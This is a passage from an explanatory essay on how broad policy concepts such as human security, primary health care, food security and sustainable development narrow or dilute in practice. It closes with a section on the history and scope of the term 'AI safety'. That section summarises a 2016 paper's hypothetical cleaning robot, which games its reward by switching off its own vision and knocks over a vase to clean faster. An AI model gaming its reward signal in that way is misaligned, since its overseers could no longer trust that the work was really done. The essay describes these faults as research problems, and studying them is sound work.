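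Administrators welcomed a definition from the Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, that divides prevention into three levels. Primary prevention stops a disease before it occurs, secondary prevention catches it early, and tertiary prevention manages it well enough to keep the patient from returning to hospital. Administrators could use the levels to track spending and measure results. But some senior leaders complained that the definition covered secondary prevention in the most detail and left primary prevention, the most ambitious part, vague. Tight budgets then narrowed the idea further, and one leader said, "If it's not cash-saving, it's just not happening."

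Leaders also complained that organizations met targets by relabelling existing work as preventive while starting little new work. Richardson and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration, and people who attend a discussion about prevention probably care more about it than most of their colleagues. The participants also saw some benefit in the narrowing. They thought the debate had progressed since earlier rounds, partly because people now had a narrower basis for tracking what they spent.

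Mandates can narrow a concept even where money is plentiful. An agency given a broad new concept looks for the parts it already knows how to handle. Muto (2020), in *Human Security Norms in East Asia*, points out that UNDP's seven components match the divisions between UN agencies and between government ministries, which made the list familiar and easy to accept. But the match also lets each ministry claim its own component and carry on as before. No ministry is then responsible for the links between components, which were UNDP's main reason for grouping them.

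Muto helped manage a research project on 11 East Asian countries for the research institute of Japan's aid agency. In Japan and South Korea, human security entered foreign policy but had not spread to domestic policy. An Indonesian officer argued that hunger or disease should count as a security matter only when it threatens the survival of all citizens. Muto explains that the army would otherwise have far too many duties. Gasper discusses threshold definitions of this kind, but the officer set the threshold by what an army can handle.

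A government department can also leave out part of a concept because another agency is responsible for it. Canada's foreign ministry left poverty and disease out of its human security program partly because the country's aid agency already dealt with them.

### Agreement by consensus

When any government negotiating a text can block it, each rejects the clauses it thinks are worse than no clause at all. The political scientist Arild Underdal called the result the law of the least ambitious programme. If all the important parties must agree, and they judge each measure only on its own merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts.

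Suppose three governments are negotiating about UNDP's seven components of human security. Government A wants help with development but does not want foreign scrutiny of its prisons. Government B cares about rights but fears the cost of promises on income and the environment. Government C will accept obligations concerning incomes and crime but not minorities, political freedom or pollution.

| Component | Government A | Government B | Government C | Binding text | Non-binding text |
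|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | No | Yes |
| Food | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | No | Yes |
| Personal | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | No | Yes |
| Community | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | No | Yes |
| Political | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | No | Yes |

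A binding treaty can cover only food and health, the two components that A, B and C all accept, although A and C would each have accepted four components and B five. A non-binding declaration can name all seven. B can let A mention the environment, and A can let B mention political freedom, because neither has to act on what the other adds.

The outcome depends heavily on the rules. If two votes out of three were enough, the treaty would also cover economic and personal security. The governments could reach the same four components through a trade in which A accepts duties on personal security and B accepts duties on income. Underdal's law does not apply to such a trade because the governments no longer judge each measure separately. The supporters of the landmine treaty instead allowed a vote and went ahead without the governments that refused.

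Each additional government can shrink the set of components that all governments accept, but can't enlarge it. If every government had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting each of seven components, three governments would share about 3.6 components on average (7 × 0.8³), and ten would share about 0.75 (7 × 0.8¹⁰). Real governments negotiate in blocs, so the set shrinks more slowly, but the calculation shows why the General Assembly agrees much more easily on aims than on duties.

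Resolution 66/290 has wide aims and creates no new legal obligations, so it seems to fit the last column of the table. But the table doesn't show that governments objected to words even in a non-binding text, because they expected other governments to quote those words later. Consensus can therefore leave a concept's subject matter unchanged while restricting what anyone may do about it.

### Who looks after the concept

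In public policy research, a "policy entrepreneur" is someone who promotes an idea and builds support for it. A powerful one can quickly win money and attention for a concept, but rivals then associate the concept with that person. Officials use the concept's name because their minister likes it, and they have reason to stop when a hostile successor takes over. Few voters follow the vocabulary of foreign policy, so the successor can drop the label with almost no political risk and present any work that continues as his own.

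Research on childcare suggests how a policy can avoid narrowing or fading. *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change* (Mohun Himmelweit and Lee, 2022) compares the expansion of care for young children in Germany, South Korea, England and Japan. The first push came under centre-left parties in all four countries. In Germany and South Korea, conservatives found their own reasons to support it, and centre-right governments carried out the largest expansions. In England, the Labour government tied childcare to its existing priorities, and the policy lost momentum. British spending peaked in 2005, five years before Labour lost power, so a change of government cannot have started the decline.

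A broad concept can also lose components because they succeed. Once a component has its own treaty, budget or office, its supporters have less need of the allies they gained through the broad concept, and they may not want to share the credit. The components that remain are the ones that have made the least progress, which makes the concept less attractive to newcomers. If this happens often, it would help explain why, as Hirsch and Levin claim, components outlive their umbrella concept.

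Muto describes the responsibility to protect as an offshoot of human security that became a norm in its own right. Governments wary of intervention had insisted on the separation, so it was not simply the choice of the norm's supporters. Human security lost a cause that had made it prominent, though in this case the separation probably helped the label more than it hurt it.

International action against landmines began in the early 1990s, but according to Krause (2005), in *Human Security*, people attached the human security label to it only after the 1997 treaty. The campaigners therefore had little to lose when Canada later dropped the term.

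Other concepts fade because too many people are responsible for them. At a UN conference in Beijing in 1995, governments adopted gender mainstreaming, which means considering equality between women and men in every policy, programme and project. They intended to move the subject from the margins of development work to its centre. Longwe (1997), in *The evaporation of gender policies in the patriarchal cooking pot*, argues that the commitment in a typical aid agency's policy instead tends to fade in the bureaucracy before it reaches the agency's projects.

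One possible reason is that nobody is responsible for a broad concept. If an agency tells every engineer and accountant to consider gender, for example, the subject becomes a low priority for all of them, and neglecting it doesn't hurt anyone's chances of promotion. If the agency instead has a unit for women's projects, an auditor knows whom to ask when those projects fail.

Longwe instead attributes the problem to resistance. She thinks gender policies threaten the agency's patriarchal tradition and would upset its "brotherly" relationship with the governments that receive its aid. If the problem is scattered responsibility, a named official with a budget should help, but staff who oppose a policy can ignore the official too. Scattered responsibility should also weaken even a harmless aim such as saving paper, whereas resistance should weaken only an aim that threatens somebody.

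Some agencies have tried to make the duty more visible. *The Micropolitics of Evaporation* (Van Eerdewijk, 2014) examines two tools used by Dutch development agencies, gender targets and gender assessments. Such tools give managers something to check, but they have the same problem as indicators, because staff will attend to whatever the target measures.

The six processes differ in what they predict and in what would count against them.

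| Process | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and indicators | Narrowing towards components that are cheap and easy to count, especially when money is short | Officials drop components before they face a budget, or go on paying for things they cannot measure |
| Existing mandates | Different agencies keep different parts of the same concept | Agencies take up unfamiliar work because of the concept |
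| Consensus | A short binding text or a long non-binding one | A binding text includes something a party opposed, and that party got nothing in return |
| Ownership by a minister or party | Fading soon after the owner loses power | The label disappears while the owner is still in power, or rivals keep it |
| Departure of successful components | Support for the umbrella falls after a component gets its own treaty, budget or office | The component's supporters go on campaigning for the umbrella |
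| Responsibility spread across departments | Dilution, in which every department mentions the concept and none changes its work | Departments change their work with nobody in charge, or the work fades just as fast where a unit is responsible |

### Why ambiguity wins support and later loses it

Eisenberg (1984), a scholar of organizational communication, challenged the common advice to always communicate clearly. According to a passage quoted in *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication*, people have several goals at once, which often conflict, and try to satisfy them all to some degree. A deliberately vague statement can help them do so. Eisenberg called one benefit "unified diversity", meaning people can share an aim while keeping their own ideas of what it involves. Vagueness also makes change easier, and it protects people in privileged positions,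 because an audience that already trusts a speaker will fill the gaps in his words favourably.

Public bodies have particular reason to be vague because they answer to many groups. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change*, which draws on a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency, argues that ambiguity can help such a body manage competing demands and encourage people to respond in various creative ways.

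Béland and Cox (2016) apply a similar idea to political coalitions. They call an idea a "coalition magnet" when its ambiguity attracts groups with different interests and policy entrepreneurs use it to bring those groups together. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. Promoters present such an idea in a new way, influential people make it respectable, and it then unites former opponents or interests people who had not cared about the issue. Human security followed much the same course. UNDP connected development with security, Axworthy and Obuchi gave the idea government backing, and aid agencies and disarmament campaigners came to use the same phrase.

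Broad concepts run into trouble when governments have to act on them. Suppose seven groups support a programme, each for the sake of one component, and the first budget covers only two. The five groups that received nothing may stop supporting the programme. The two that were funded now have budgets to defend, and they gain nothing from sharing a name with the other five. Even equal funding might leave all seven feeling misled, because the vague wording had let each group believe that its own component was the programme's main purpose.

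An aim that is too vague may also be hard to correct, because nobody knows exactly what needs correcting. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) cite this argument about high ambiguity, but they also review work that treats ambiguity as a resource.

Several studies suggest that breadth is not always a disadvantage. *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas* (Béland and Cox, 2024) argues that solidarity and sustainability have proved resilient even when opponents tried to discredit them. Its examples don't show how often this happens, because researchers studying robustness are unlikely to choose ideas that people stopped using. Mohun Himmelweit and Lee's childcare study is more useful because its cases turned out differently. They argue that reform went further where its promoters tied it to a broad set of problems. In Germany and South Korea, promoters presented childcare as an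 answer to several threats to the country's future. In Japan they connected it mainly with the low birth rate, and in England with several problems that they never linked together.

In South Korea, the share of children under three in childcare rose from 38 percent in 2010 to 63 percent in 2018. Germany's share rose from 17 to 38 percent between 2005 and 2018, while England's stayed close to 37 percent. Japan fits the argument less well, because its share doubled from 16 to 32 percent, an increase not far short of Germany's.

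These findings are compatible with the trouble over human security because the two cases were ambiguous about different things. A conservative worried about the birth rate and a feminist who wanted more women in work had different reasons for supporting childcare, but both were asking for the same nursery places. Similarly, residents of the street in the first example can agree on speed bumps even if one fears for her children and another just wants quiet at night. Human security was vague about what a government should buy as well as why, so its supporters could agree on the phrase and still want different budgets. The landmine treaty was more like childcare, since a general and a bishop could support the same ban for different reasons.

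Trust also matters, as Eisenberg's point about audiences implies. *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas* (Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, 2024) compares two terms that the European Commission used to win over member states. "Europe of Knowledge" helped governments agree on education policy, because they came to see cooperation as a way to pursue their own interests. "Solidarity" drew attention to the people arriving at the EU's southern border but did not produce lasting agreement on how to distribute asylum seekers. The article attributes much of the difference to mistrust of the Commission and hostile negotiations.

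At least part of the difference between asylum and education has a simpler explanation than mistrust. A new system for distributing asylum seekers would have visibly burdened some countries, while governments could cooperate on education without any comparable burden. Mistrust still helps explain the UN debate on human security, where some delegates distrusted a draft that Japan welcomed.

### When reinterpretation is normal

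Research on norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave, supports a more favourable view of this process. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a norm. Promoters first persuade some states to accept it, then it spreads quickly after a tipping point, and finally people take it for granted. If a label drops out of use at that last stage, it may be because the norm has succeeded, much as few people now argue about the abolition of slavery. This interpretation applies only if the work continued after the label faded.

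Amitav Acharya found that Southeast Asian governments altered foreign norms about security to fit existing local beliefs and practices, rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. He called this localization. Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True went further in their work on gender equality at the United Nations. They argued that norms often spread because they are vague enough for people to give them different content, and that this content keeps changing after governments adopt them. One of their cases was gender mainstreaming, the kind of policy that Longwe saw evaporating, but they treated its reinterpretation as a normal process.

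Muto treats human security as a "norm-complex", a bundle of norms that can conflict with one another, as protection from above may with empowerment from below. If promoters cannot rank the norms, they in effect release a test version and let users help finish it. On this view, Canada and Japan were both helping to finish the concept, and there is no reason to treat UNDP's 1994 list as the correct version from which they departed.

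A change to a concept is not always a loss, but a government that says it has adapted a concept may have changed only its vocabulary, or nothing at all. Muto reports that China, Myanmar and Singapore pursued policies in line with human security without using the term, but they might well have pursued those policies even if the concept had not existed. Most of the people interviewed in the East Asian project thought the principles were important, but few people would probably say that freedom from hunger and violence did not matter.

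The same event can be both localization and narrowing, so it is more useful to look at how officials' work changed. A government that drops four of human security's seven components has narrowed the concept, but it has still established the norm locally if it combines the other three with local practice in a way that changes what its officials do. Keeping all seven on paper while officials carry on as before neither localizes the concept nor applies it. Norm theory also gives little account of money, so it can easily miss dilution.

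### What the human security record can test

Hirsch and Levin proposed that an umbrella concept is more vulnerable to challenges to its validity when practitioners do not support it. Human security had such support from the start. Krause observes that the concept came from the policy world, not from academics, and he lists more than a dozen bodies that were using it by 2005, including Oxfam, the UN refugee agency and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi. He admits that they liked it partly as a slogan but thinks it also helped them connect separate initiatives.

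The proposition holds if read strictly, because the critics did not end the use of the concept in Canada or at the United Nations. But practitioners protected human security only from the critics' kind of challenge, and they also exposed it to elections, vetoes and budget cuts, which rarely affect a purely academic concept.

Some practitioners, including Canada's officials, favoured the narrow version of human security. Krause, a professor who was also programme director of the Small Arms Survey, a research project on guns and other light weapons, supported it too and called the broad version a "shopping list". Hirsch and Levin's two camps, umbrella advocates and validity police, do not match the division between practitioners and scholars.

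Another weakness of the test is that nobody can rerun it without the practitioners. Organizational effectiveness collapsed as a concept and human security did not, but the two differ in so many ways that comparing them proves little. A label's survival is also poor evidence of how much support it has, as the shrinking trust fund shows.

The same record is not enough to separate several of the six processes. Canada may have dropped non-violent threats because of the program's modest budget or because of the aid agency's existing mandate. The program's output slightly favours the mandate explanation, because most of the money went to conferences and reports, which diplomats know how to organize. Evaluators found it hard to say what these achieved, so an official choosing by indicators should have preferred something easier to measure. However, conferences are cheap, so the modest budget could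 also explain the choice.

At the United Nations, it is hard to separate the effect of deciding by consensus from what the majority wanted. Japan and many other governments already wanted to exclude the use of force, so a majority vote might have produced nearly the same resolution.

Ownership best fits the term's disappearance in Canada, which followed the 2006 election. But by then the landmine treaty, the International Criminal Court and the responsibility to protect all existed independently of the label, so its former supporters had less reason to defend it. If ownership were the whole explanation, the Liberals should have brought the term back after 2015, but they did not. This may be because its most successful parts no longer depended on it, or the term may just have grown old, as Small suggested.

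Japan's record fits poorly with the idea that concepts fade when no unit is responsible for them. The government applied human security to all its foreign aid, as that explanation requires, but the sharpest cut was to the trust fund, which had its own staff and budget. A unit with a clear responsibility is also easy to single out for savings. Separating these processes would require studying concepts that met different conditions, such as one backed by binding law or one that rival parties had both adopted.

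## Have other broad concepts kept their scope?

Writers on broad concepts often cite human security because its leading Western sponsor dropped it, which makes it a risky case to generalize from. Studying concepts that lasted as well would reveal more about why human security narrowed or faded. Breadth, tight budgets and changes of government may look like causes of decline only because nobody has checked whether the same conditions held for concepts that lasted.

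Primary health care, food security, sustainable development and environmental security are useful comparisons. Governments officially adopted all four, but the outcomes were very different.

### Primary health care

In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met in Alma-Ata, the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan, at a conference held by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's agency, UNICEF. The historian Cueto (2004) traces their ideas partly to China's "barefoot doctors", villagers with basic medical training, and partly to medical missionaries. The delegates approved the *Declaration of Alma-Ata* (International Conference on Primary Health Care, 1978) by acclamation. They defined primary health care as including at least eight things: health education, food and nutrition, safe water and sanitation, care for mothers and children, immunization, control of local diseases,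 treatment of common illnesses and injuries, and essential drugs. They also wanted agriculture, housing and other sectors to help, and communities to have a say in planning their own care. Their goal was for everyone to be healthy enough by 2000 to lead a productive life. Like UNDP in 1994, they hoped disarmament would free up some of the money for this.

The next year, Walsh and Warren (1980) proposed a much shorter list in *Selective Primary Health Care*, first published in 1979. They called the Alma-Ata goal "above reproach" but unattainable, because it would cost too much and need too many trained people. They ranked infections by how common they were, how many people they killed or disabled, and how feasible they were to control. Malaria ranked above roundworm and Lassa fever because it killed about a million African children a year and spraying or drugs could prevent much of it. Roundworm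 infected about a billion people but rarely killed them, and Lassa fever killed a large share of its victims, but nobody knew how to control it.

Walsh and Warren proposed an "interim" package of childhood vaccines, tetanus shots for pregnant women, encouragement of breastfeeding, malaria drugs for feverish children, and oral rehydration (salts, sugar and water) for children with diarrhoea. A mobile team could deliver it by visiting every four to six months. They estimated that the package would cost $200 to $250 per infant or child death prevented, compared with $3,600 to $4,300 for community water supplies and sanitation. The median for basic primary health care was about $700 per infant death prevented.

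The comparison was less solid than it looked. Nobody had yet tried such a package, so Walsh and Warren were comparing an estimate with the results of real projects. Those projects cost between $144 and $20,000 per infant death prevented, and the lowest figure, for medical care at Narangwal in India, was below their estimate for the package. They also counted only deaths, and acknowledged that this left out the hours that a new well saved women who carried water.

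The Rockefeller Foundation built a conference around the paper at Bellagio, Italy, in 1979. Over the next few years, the package became four techniques known as GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunization. James Grant, who took over UNICEF in 1980, made them the basis of a campaign for child survival. GOBI left out pneumonia, one of the main killers of small children, because treatment required antibiotics, which health workers without medical degrees could not legally give in many countries. According to *Alma-Ata 30 years on* (Lawn, Rohde and colleagues, 2008), most of the effort within GOBI went to oral rehydration and immunization, which were affordable and easy to track.

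Of the processes that can narrow a concept, budgets and indicators fit this history best. WHO had no large fund for training village health workers or building clinics, and the debt crisis of the 1980s cut health spending in many poor countries. Donors preferred short programmes with clear budgets. Cueto recounts that many Latin American health ministries created an underfunded primary health care programme and concentrated on one or two of the GOBI techniques.

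The case for the short list is strong. Parents whose children avoided measles in 1986 had little reason to wish that the money had gone into a plan for the year 2000. Grant thought that agencies had to make the best use of limited money and brief political opportunities, and he meant to add more services once the first had succeeded. The share of the world's children who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 20 percent to 75 percent in about ten years. In Colombia, where priests, teachers and police officers helped with the campaign, coverage of infants rose from 9 percent in 1975 to 87 percent in 1990.

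The number of lives saved is harder to establish. A tribute to Grant published by UNICEF credits his campaign with saving more than 25 million children, but it is not an evaluation. The modelling study *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines prevented 154 million deaths, 146 million of them among children under five, in the half century after WHO launched its immunization programme in 1974, four years before Alma-Ata. Immunization therefore predated the umbrella concept, and it did very well after donors had dropped most of the other components.

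Kenneth Newell, who had helped to develop primary health care at WHO, called the selective version a "counter-revolution" and a threat. He and other critics thought it treated the diseases of poverty without touching their causes. Rehydration salts save a child with diarrhoea, but the child will soon be ill again if the family still drinks dirty water. Lawn and colleagues think that community participation has suffered most among the principles of Alma-Ata. They also report that vaccine coverage fell to 71 percent by 1999, partly because of Grant's departure and weaker tracking of results. Some countries that began with GOBI, including Thailand and Mexico, went on to build comprehensive health systems, as Grant had hoped, but in Nigeria even immunization remained low.

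Almost nobody evaluated the two approaches against each other during the long debate over them. The record shows that the selective approach could raise vaccine coverage quickly, but it doesn't show whether the broad approach would have saved more or fewer people with the same money.

The broad version later returned in official texts. In 2018, governments reaffirmed the commitments of Alma-Ata in WHO and UNICEF's *Declaration of Astana*. The announcement, *New global commitment to Primary Health Care for all at Astana Conference*, acknowledged that resources had gone overwhelmingly to single diseases. *Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum*, a paper from 2026, still describes two competing visions. The concept narrowed in the programmes of UNICEF and the donors and was diluted at WHO, although WHO never officially gave up the broad definition.

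### Food security

Food security began as a narrow idea about supply. Harvests failed in several countries in 1972, the Soviet Union bought huge amounts of grain, and world wheat prices roughly tripled. At the World Food Conference in Rome in November 1974, governments described food security as having enough basic foods in the world at all times to support growing consumption and offset swings in production and prices. By that definition, a government could improve food security by growing more wheat or filling a grain store.

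In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen, who later co-chaired the Commission on Human Security, argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, even if there is plenty in the market. Bangladesh had more food per head in the famine year of 1974 than in the years just before and after, but floods had left farm labourers without work as the price of rice rose sharply. Sen made a similar argument about the Bengal famine of 1943. Other scholars dispute his supply figures for Bengal, but few now think that having enough food in a country guarantees that everyone eats.

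In the 1970s and 1980s, new crop varieties greatly increased harvests in Asia, and India built up large grain stocks while many Indians remained hungry. In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) expanded its concept of food security to include people's physical and economic access to food, and in 1986 the World Bank wrote of everyone having enough food for an active, healthy life. At the World Food Summit in November 1996, governments adopted a definition that requires all people, at all times, to have physical and economic access to sufficient, safe and nutritious food that suits their needs and preferences. Under this definition, a labourer who can't afford food is food insecure even if there is plenty of it nearby.

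The concept was easier to widen because everything governments added concerned whether people can eat, which left it with an obvious boundary. Those who benefited from the old definition, such as grain exporters and agriculture ministries, lost nothing under the new one, and aid agencies gained a reason to support wages, cash payments and school meals. The new definition also created no legal duties. The United States stated for the record in 1996 that it regarded the right to adequate food as an aspiration that imposed no international obligations.

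The wider concept also led to new measurements. FAO's older indicator estimates how many people get too few calories, about 673 million in 2024. A newer one uses eight survey questions, such as whether people have skipped meals or worried about running out of food for lack of money. It puts the number who are moderately or severely food insecure at 2.3 billion, more than three times as many. A minister who reports only the calorie count can still claim a much smaller problem.

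Governments have achieved less than the definition calls for. In 1996, leaders promised to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015, but FAO found that it had fallen by only about a fifth since the early 1990s. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, received nearly $10 billion in 2024 and warned of a drop of about 40 percent in 2025. In September 2025 the US Department of Agriculture said it would end its annual report on food security in American households, calling it redundant and politicized. A government that dislikes a broad concept can therefore stop measuring it without changing the definition.

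Food security still leaves out some questions about food, including who controls the land and the trade. La Vía Campesina, an international peasant movement, promoted "food sovereignty" in 1996 for that reason. Food security therefore passes Sartori's test that a concept must exclude something, and this may be part of why officials have found it usable.

### Sustainable development

In 1987 a UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's prime minister, defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The definition could cover almost any policy with long-term effects. Governments adopted the idea at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, along with Agenda 21, a non-binding plan of 40 chapters.

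For a time, a shorter list, the eight Millennium Development Goals, got more of the attention. UN officials drew it up after a summit in 2000, and it dealt mainly with poverty, schooling and disease, with only one goal covering the environment. Governments wrote the successor list themselves. Seventy countries shared the 30 seats of the working group that drafted it, and each could press for the subjects it cared about. Britain's government wanted no more than 12 goals, but in September 2015 all 193 members of the United Nations adopted 17, with 169 targets on subjects from hunger to fisheries. Such a long list is roughly what one would expect from agreement by consensus, since none of the targets is legally binding.

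The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) assesses the 139 targets that have enough data to show a trend. The target counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages.

| Progress | Share of assessed targets | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| On track or already met | 15% | 21 |
| Moderate | 21% | 29 |
| Marginal | 32% | 44 |
| None | 17% | 24 |
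| Worse than in 2015 | 15% | 21 |

Another 30 targets can't be assessed, so governments are known to be on course for only about one in eight of all the targets they promised to meet. SDSN's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), from the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a group of research institutions, similarly projects that governments will achieve 16 percent of the targets by 2030. The results were nearly the same a year earlier, when Xinhua's *UN report shows insufficient progress on SDGs* (2025) put 35 percent of targets on track, evidently including those making moderate progress, and 18 percent moving backward.

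The United Nations estimates that developing countries are about $4 trillion a year short of what the Sustainable Development Goals would cost. Foreign aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, the largest drop on record, which returned it to about its level when governments adopted the goals.

Some of the gains since the Sustainable Development Goals were adopted in 2015 are large. Electricity now reaches 92 percent of people, and 134 countries have met the target for reducing child deaths. But cheaper solar panels and decades of vaccination would have brought some of these gains without the goals. Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies in a 2022 *Nature Sustainability* paper and found that the goals had changed how governments talk much more than what they legislate or fund.

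The goals have had a clearer effect on statistics. The UN's database grew from 115 indicators in 2016 to 233 in 2026. Almost 40 percent of the indicators lacked an agreed method at the start, but all of them now have one. Data are best on subjects such as health, water and energy. For gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice, fewer than a third of the indicators have enough data to show a trend. As with primary health care, officials find some parts of the concept much easier to count than others, but governments have kept the others on the list of goals.

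Sustainable development has therefore kept its scope but become considerably diluted. The United States told the General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, and SDSN now describes the country as actively opposed to sustainable development. Most other governments remain committed to the framework, at least officially.

### Environmental security

Environmental security grew out of the same debates. The Brundtland commission gave a chapter to the links between environmental damage and conflict, and researchers led by Thomas Homer-Dixon at the University of Toronto studied whether shortages of farmland, water and forests led to violence. In 1994, UNDP made environmental security one of the seven components of human security. Daniel Deudney was among the early critics, arguing in 1990 that armies were poorly suited to environmental problems and that talk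 of national security encouraged rivalry where countries needed to cooperate.

The Clinton administration created a senior post for environmental security at the Pentagon in 1993. The office's staff dealt mostly with polluted bases and compliance with environmental law. The Pentagon also worked with Norway and Russia on radioactive waste from Russia's northern fleet. The George W. Bush administration changed the post to one for "installations and environment". The clean-up of the bases continued because American law still required it.

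Governments have also applied the word "security" to climate change. In April 2007 Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on climate. The same month, a group of retired American officers called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning it makes existing dangers worse. The UN set up a small Climate Security Mechanism in 2018, and NATO adopted an action plan on climate change and security in 2021. That December, 12 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a resolution treating climate change as a factor in conflict, but Russia vetoed it.

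Climate change had advantages that the broader concept of environmental security lacked. Governments had signed a climate treaty in 1992, an international scientific panel reported regularly, and anyone could follow warming through a single temperature figure. Supporters of environmental security had to explain what toxic waste, overfishing and soil erosion had in common.

Those other problems mostly lost their claim to be security matters. Air pollution is the clearest example, since WHO estimates that it kills about seven million people a year, far more than war does. Treaties on hazardous waste, biodiversity and desertification still cover many of the rest. But officials who look only for the effects of a warmer climate could misread some problems or miss them entirely. The Aral Sea, for example, shrank mainly because Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton.

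The successor concept is also vulnerable. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said his department did not do "climate change crap".

### What the lasting concepts have in common

The four signs give a different pattern for each concept.

| Concept | Label | Stated scope | Resources | Work on components | Outcome |
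|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary health care | In use | Wide in WHO's texts; a few techniques in UNICEF's campaign | Mostly for single diseases | Immunization grew; community participation lagged | Narrowing among donors, dilution at WHO |
| Food security | In use | Wider than in 1974 | Large agencies, but aid is falling; few legal duties | Continues | Widening |
| Sustainable development | In use | Wide, with 169 targets | About $4 trillion a year short; no legal duties | Continues, though much of it might have happened anyway | Dilution |
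| Environmental security | Mostly out of use | Lapsed; the climate part survives | Moved to climate and other environmental budgets | Continues under climate security and separate treaties | Fading and substitution |

A measurable core seems to have helped food security keep its scope, but measurement also helped to narrow primary health care. This may be because officials measured a result for food security and the use of one method for primary health care. Governments can reduce the hunger recorded in surveys through better harvests, higher wages or school meals, so all of these remain part of food security. Better housing, by contrast, doesn't raise vaccine coverage. Sustainable development has no core measure, but every goal has indicators, so each part has people who defend it.

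Permanent agencies have protected definitions better than they have protected budgets. FAO has worked on food since 1945, and a UN forum reviews the sustainable development goals every year. WHO kept the broad version of primary health care in its texts through decades when donors preferred a narrower one. The American post for environmental security, by contrast, depended on one administration. The UN's Human Security Unit has also kept its label and wide definition, with very little money.

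Broad concepts also seem more likely to keep their scope when many different groups have a stake in them. Farmers, grain exporters and aid agencies all have their own reasons to support food security. When the United States turned against sustainable development, other governments still had targets, national reports and staff working on the goals. By contrast, few Canadians had much to lose when their foreign ministry stopped using the term "human security".

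Four cases cannot show that any of these features keeps a concept broad. The three features can be present or absent in eight combinations, and four concepts can cover at most half of them. Knowing that a concept has lasted also makes it easy to find "broad ownership" in it. A concept may attract owners and agencies because it is already doing well. The cases are also not independent, since hunger, health and climate change are all among the 17 goals.

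These four concepts are all famous, so choosing them also repeats part of the selection problem. A fairer test would take every broad concept that governments endorsed at the UN conferences of the 1990s and follow each one for 30 years, recording its features before looking at what happened to it. Some of those concepts are probably so obscure now that a researcher would have to search the archives to learn what they were meant to cover.

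## What does "AI safety" cover, and who disputes it?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and people in it disagree about which harms it includes. A small group first used the term for the danger of very powerful machines, and its meaning later expanded to include bias, misinformation, mental health and jobs. By contrast, human security began with UNDP's seven components, and governments later narrowed it.

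### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human ones. The next year, people who shared this worry gained money and institutions. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, held an "AI safety conference" in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research, according to the institute's *The AI Wars* (2015).

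The name "AI safety" was partly tactical. *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, an essay by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, describes the name's adoption around 2015 as an effort to make the fear of human extinction respectable. The word "safety" grouped that fear with ordinary problems, such as self-driving car crashes. This is one insider's interpretation, but it fits later events.

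Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from mistakes in designing or training a system. They noted that people often called work on this problem "AI safety". They supported research on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but treated it as separate. They also thought that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligence was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. Their five problems all arise with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

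- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean, and its designers rewarded it only for cleaning.
- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody can check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional checks to bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones.
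- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers could study all five faults in small systems, and these would matter more in powerful ones. Someone who feared human extinction and someone who wanted a better cleaning robot could therefore support the same experiment, much as conservatives and feminists could support the same nursery places.

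### How the term spread

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments adopted the term "AI safety" and broadened it. In November 2023, as Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the mandate of the new US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He wrote that people working on biased algorithms had, until recently, seen themselves as part of a different field.

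Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term "AI safety" had always been broad and that the British were trying to narrow it. Some evidence supports her view. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a review that she and Balint Gyevnar did of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

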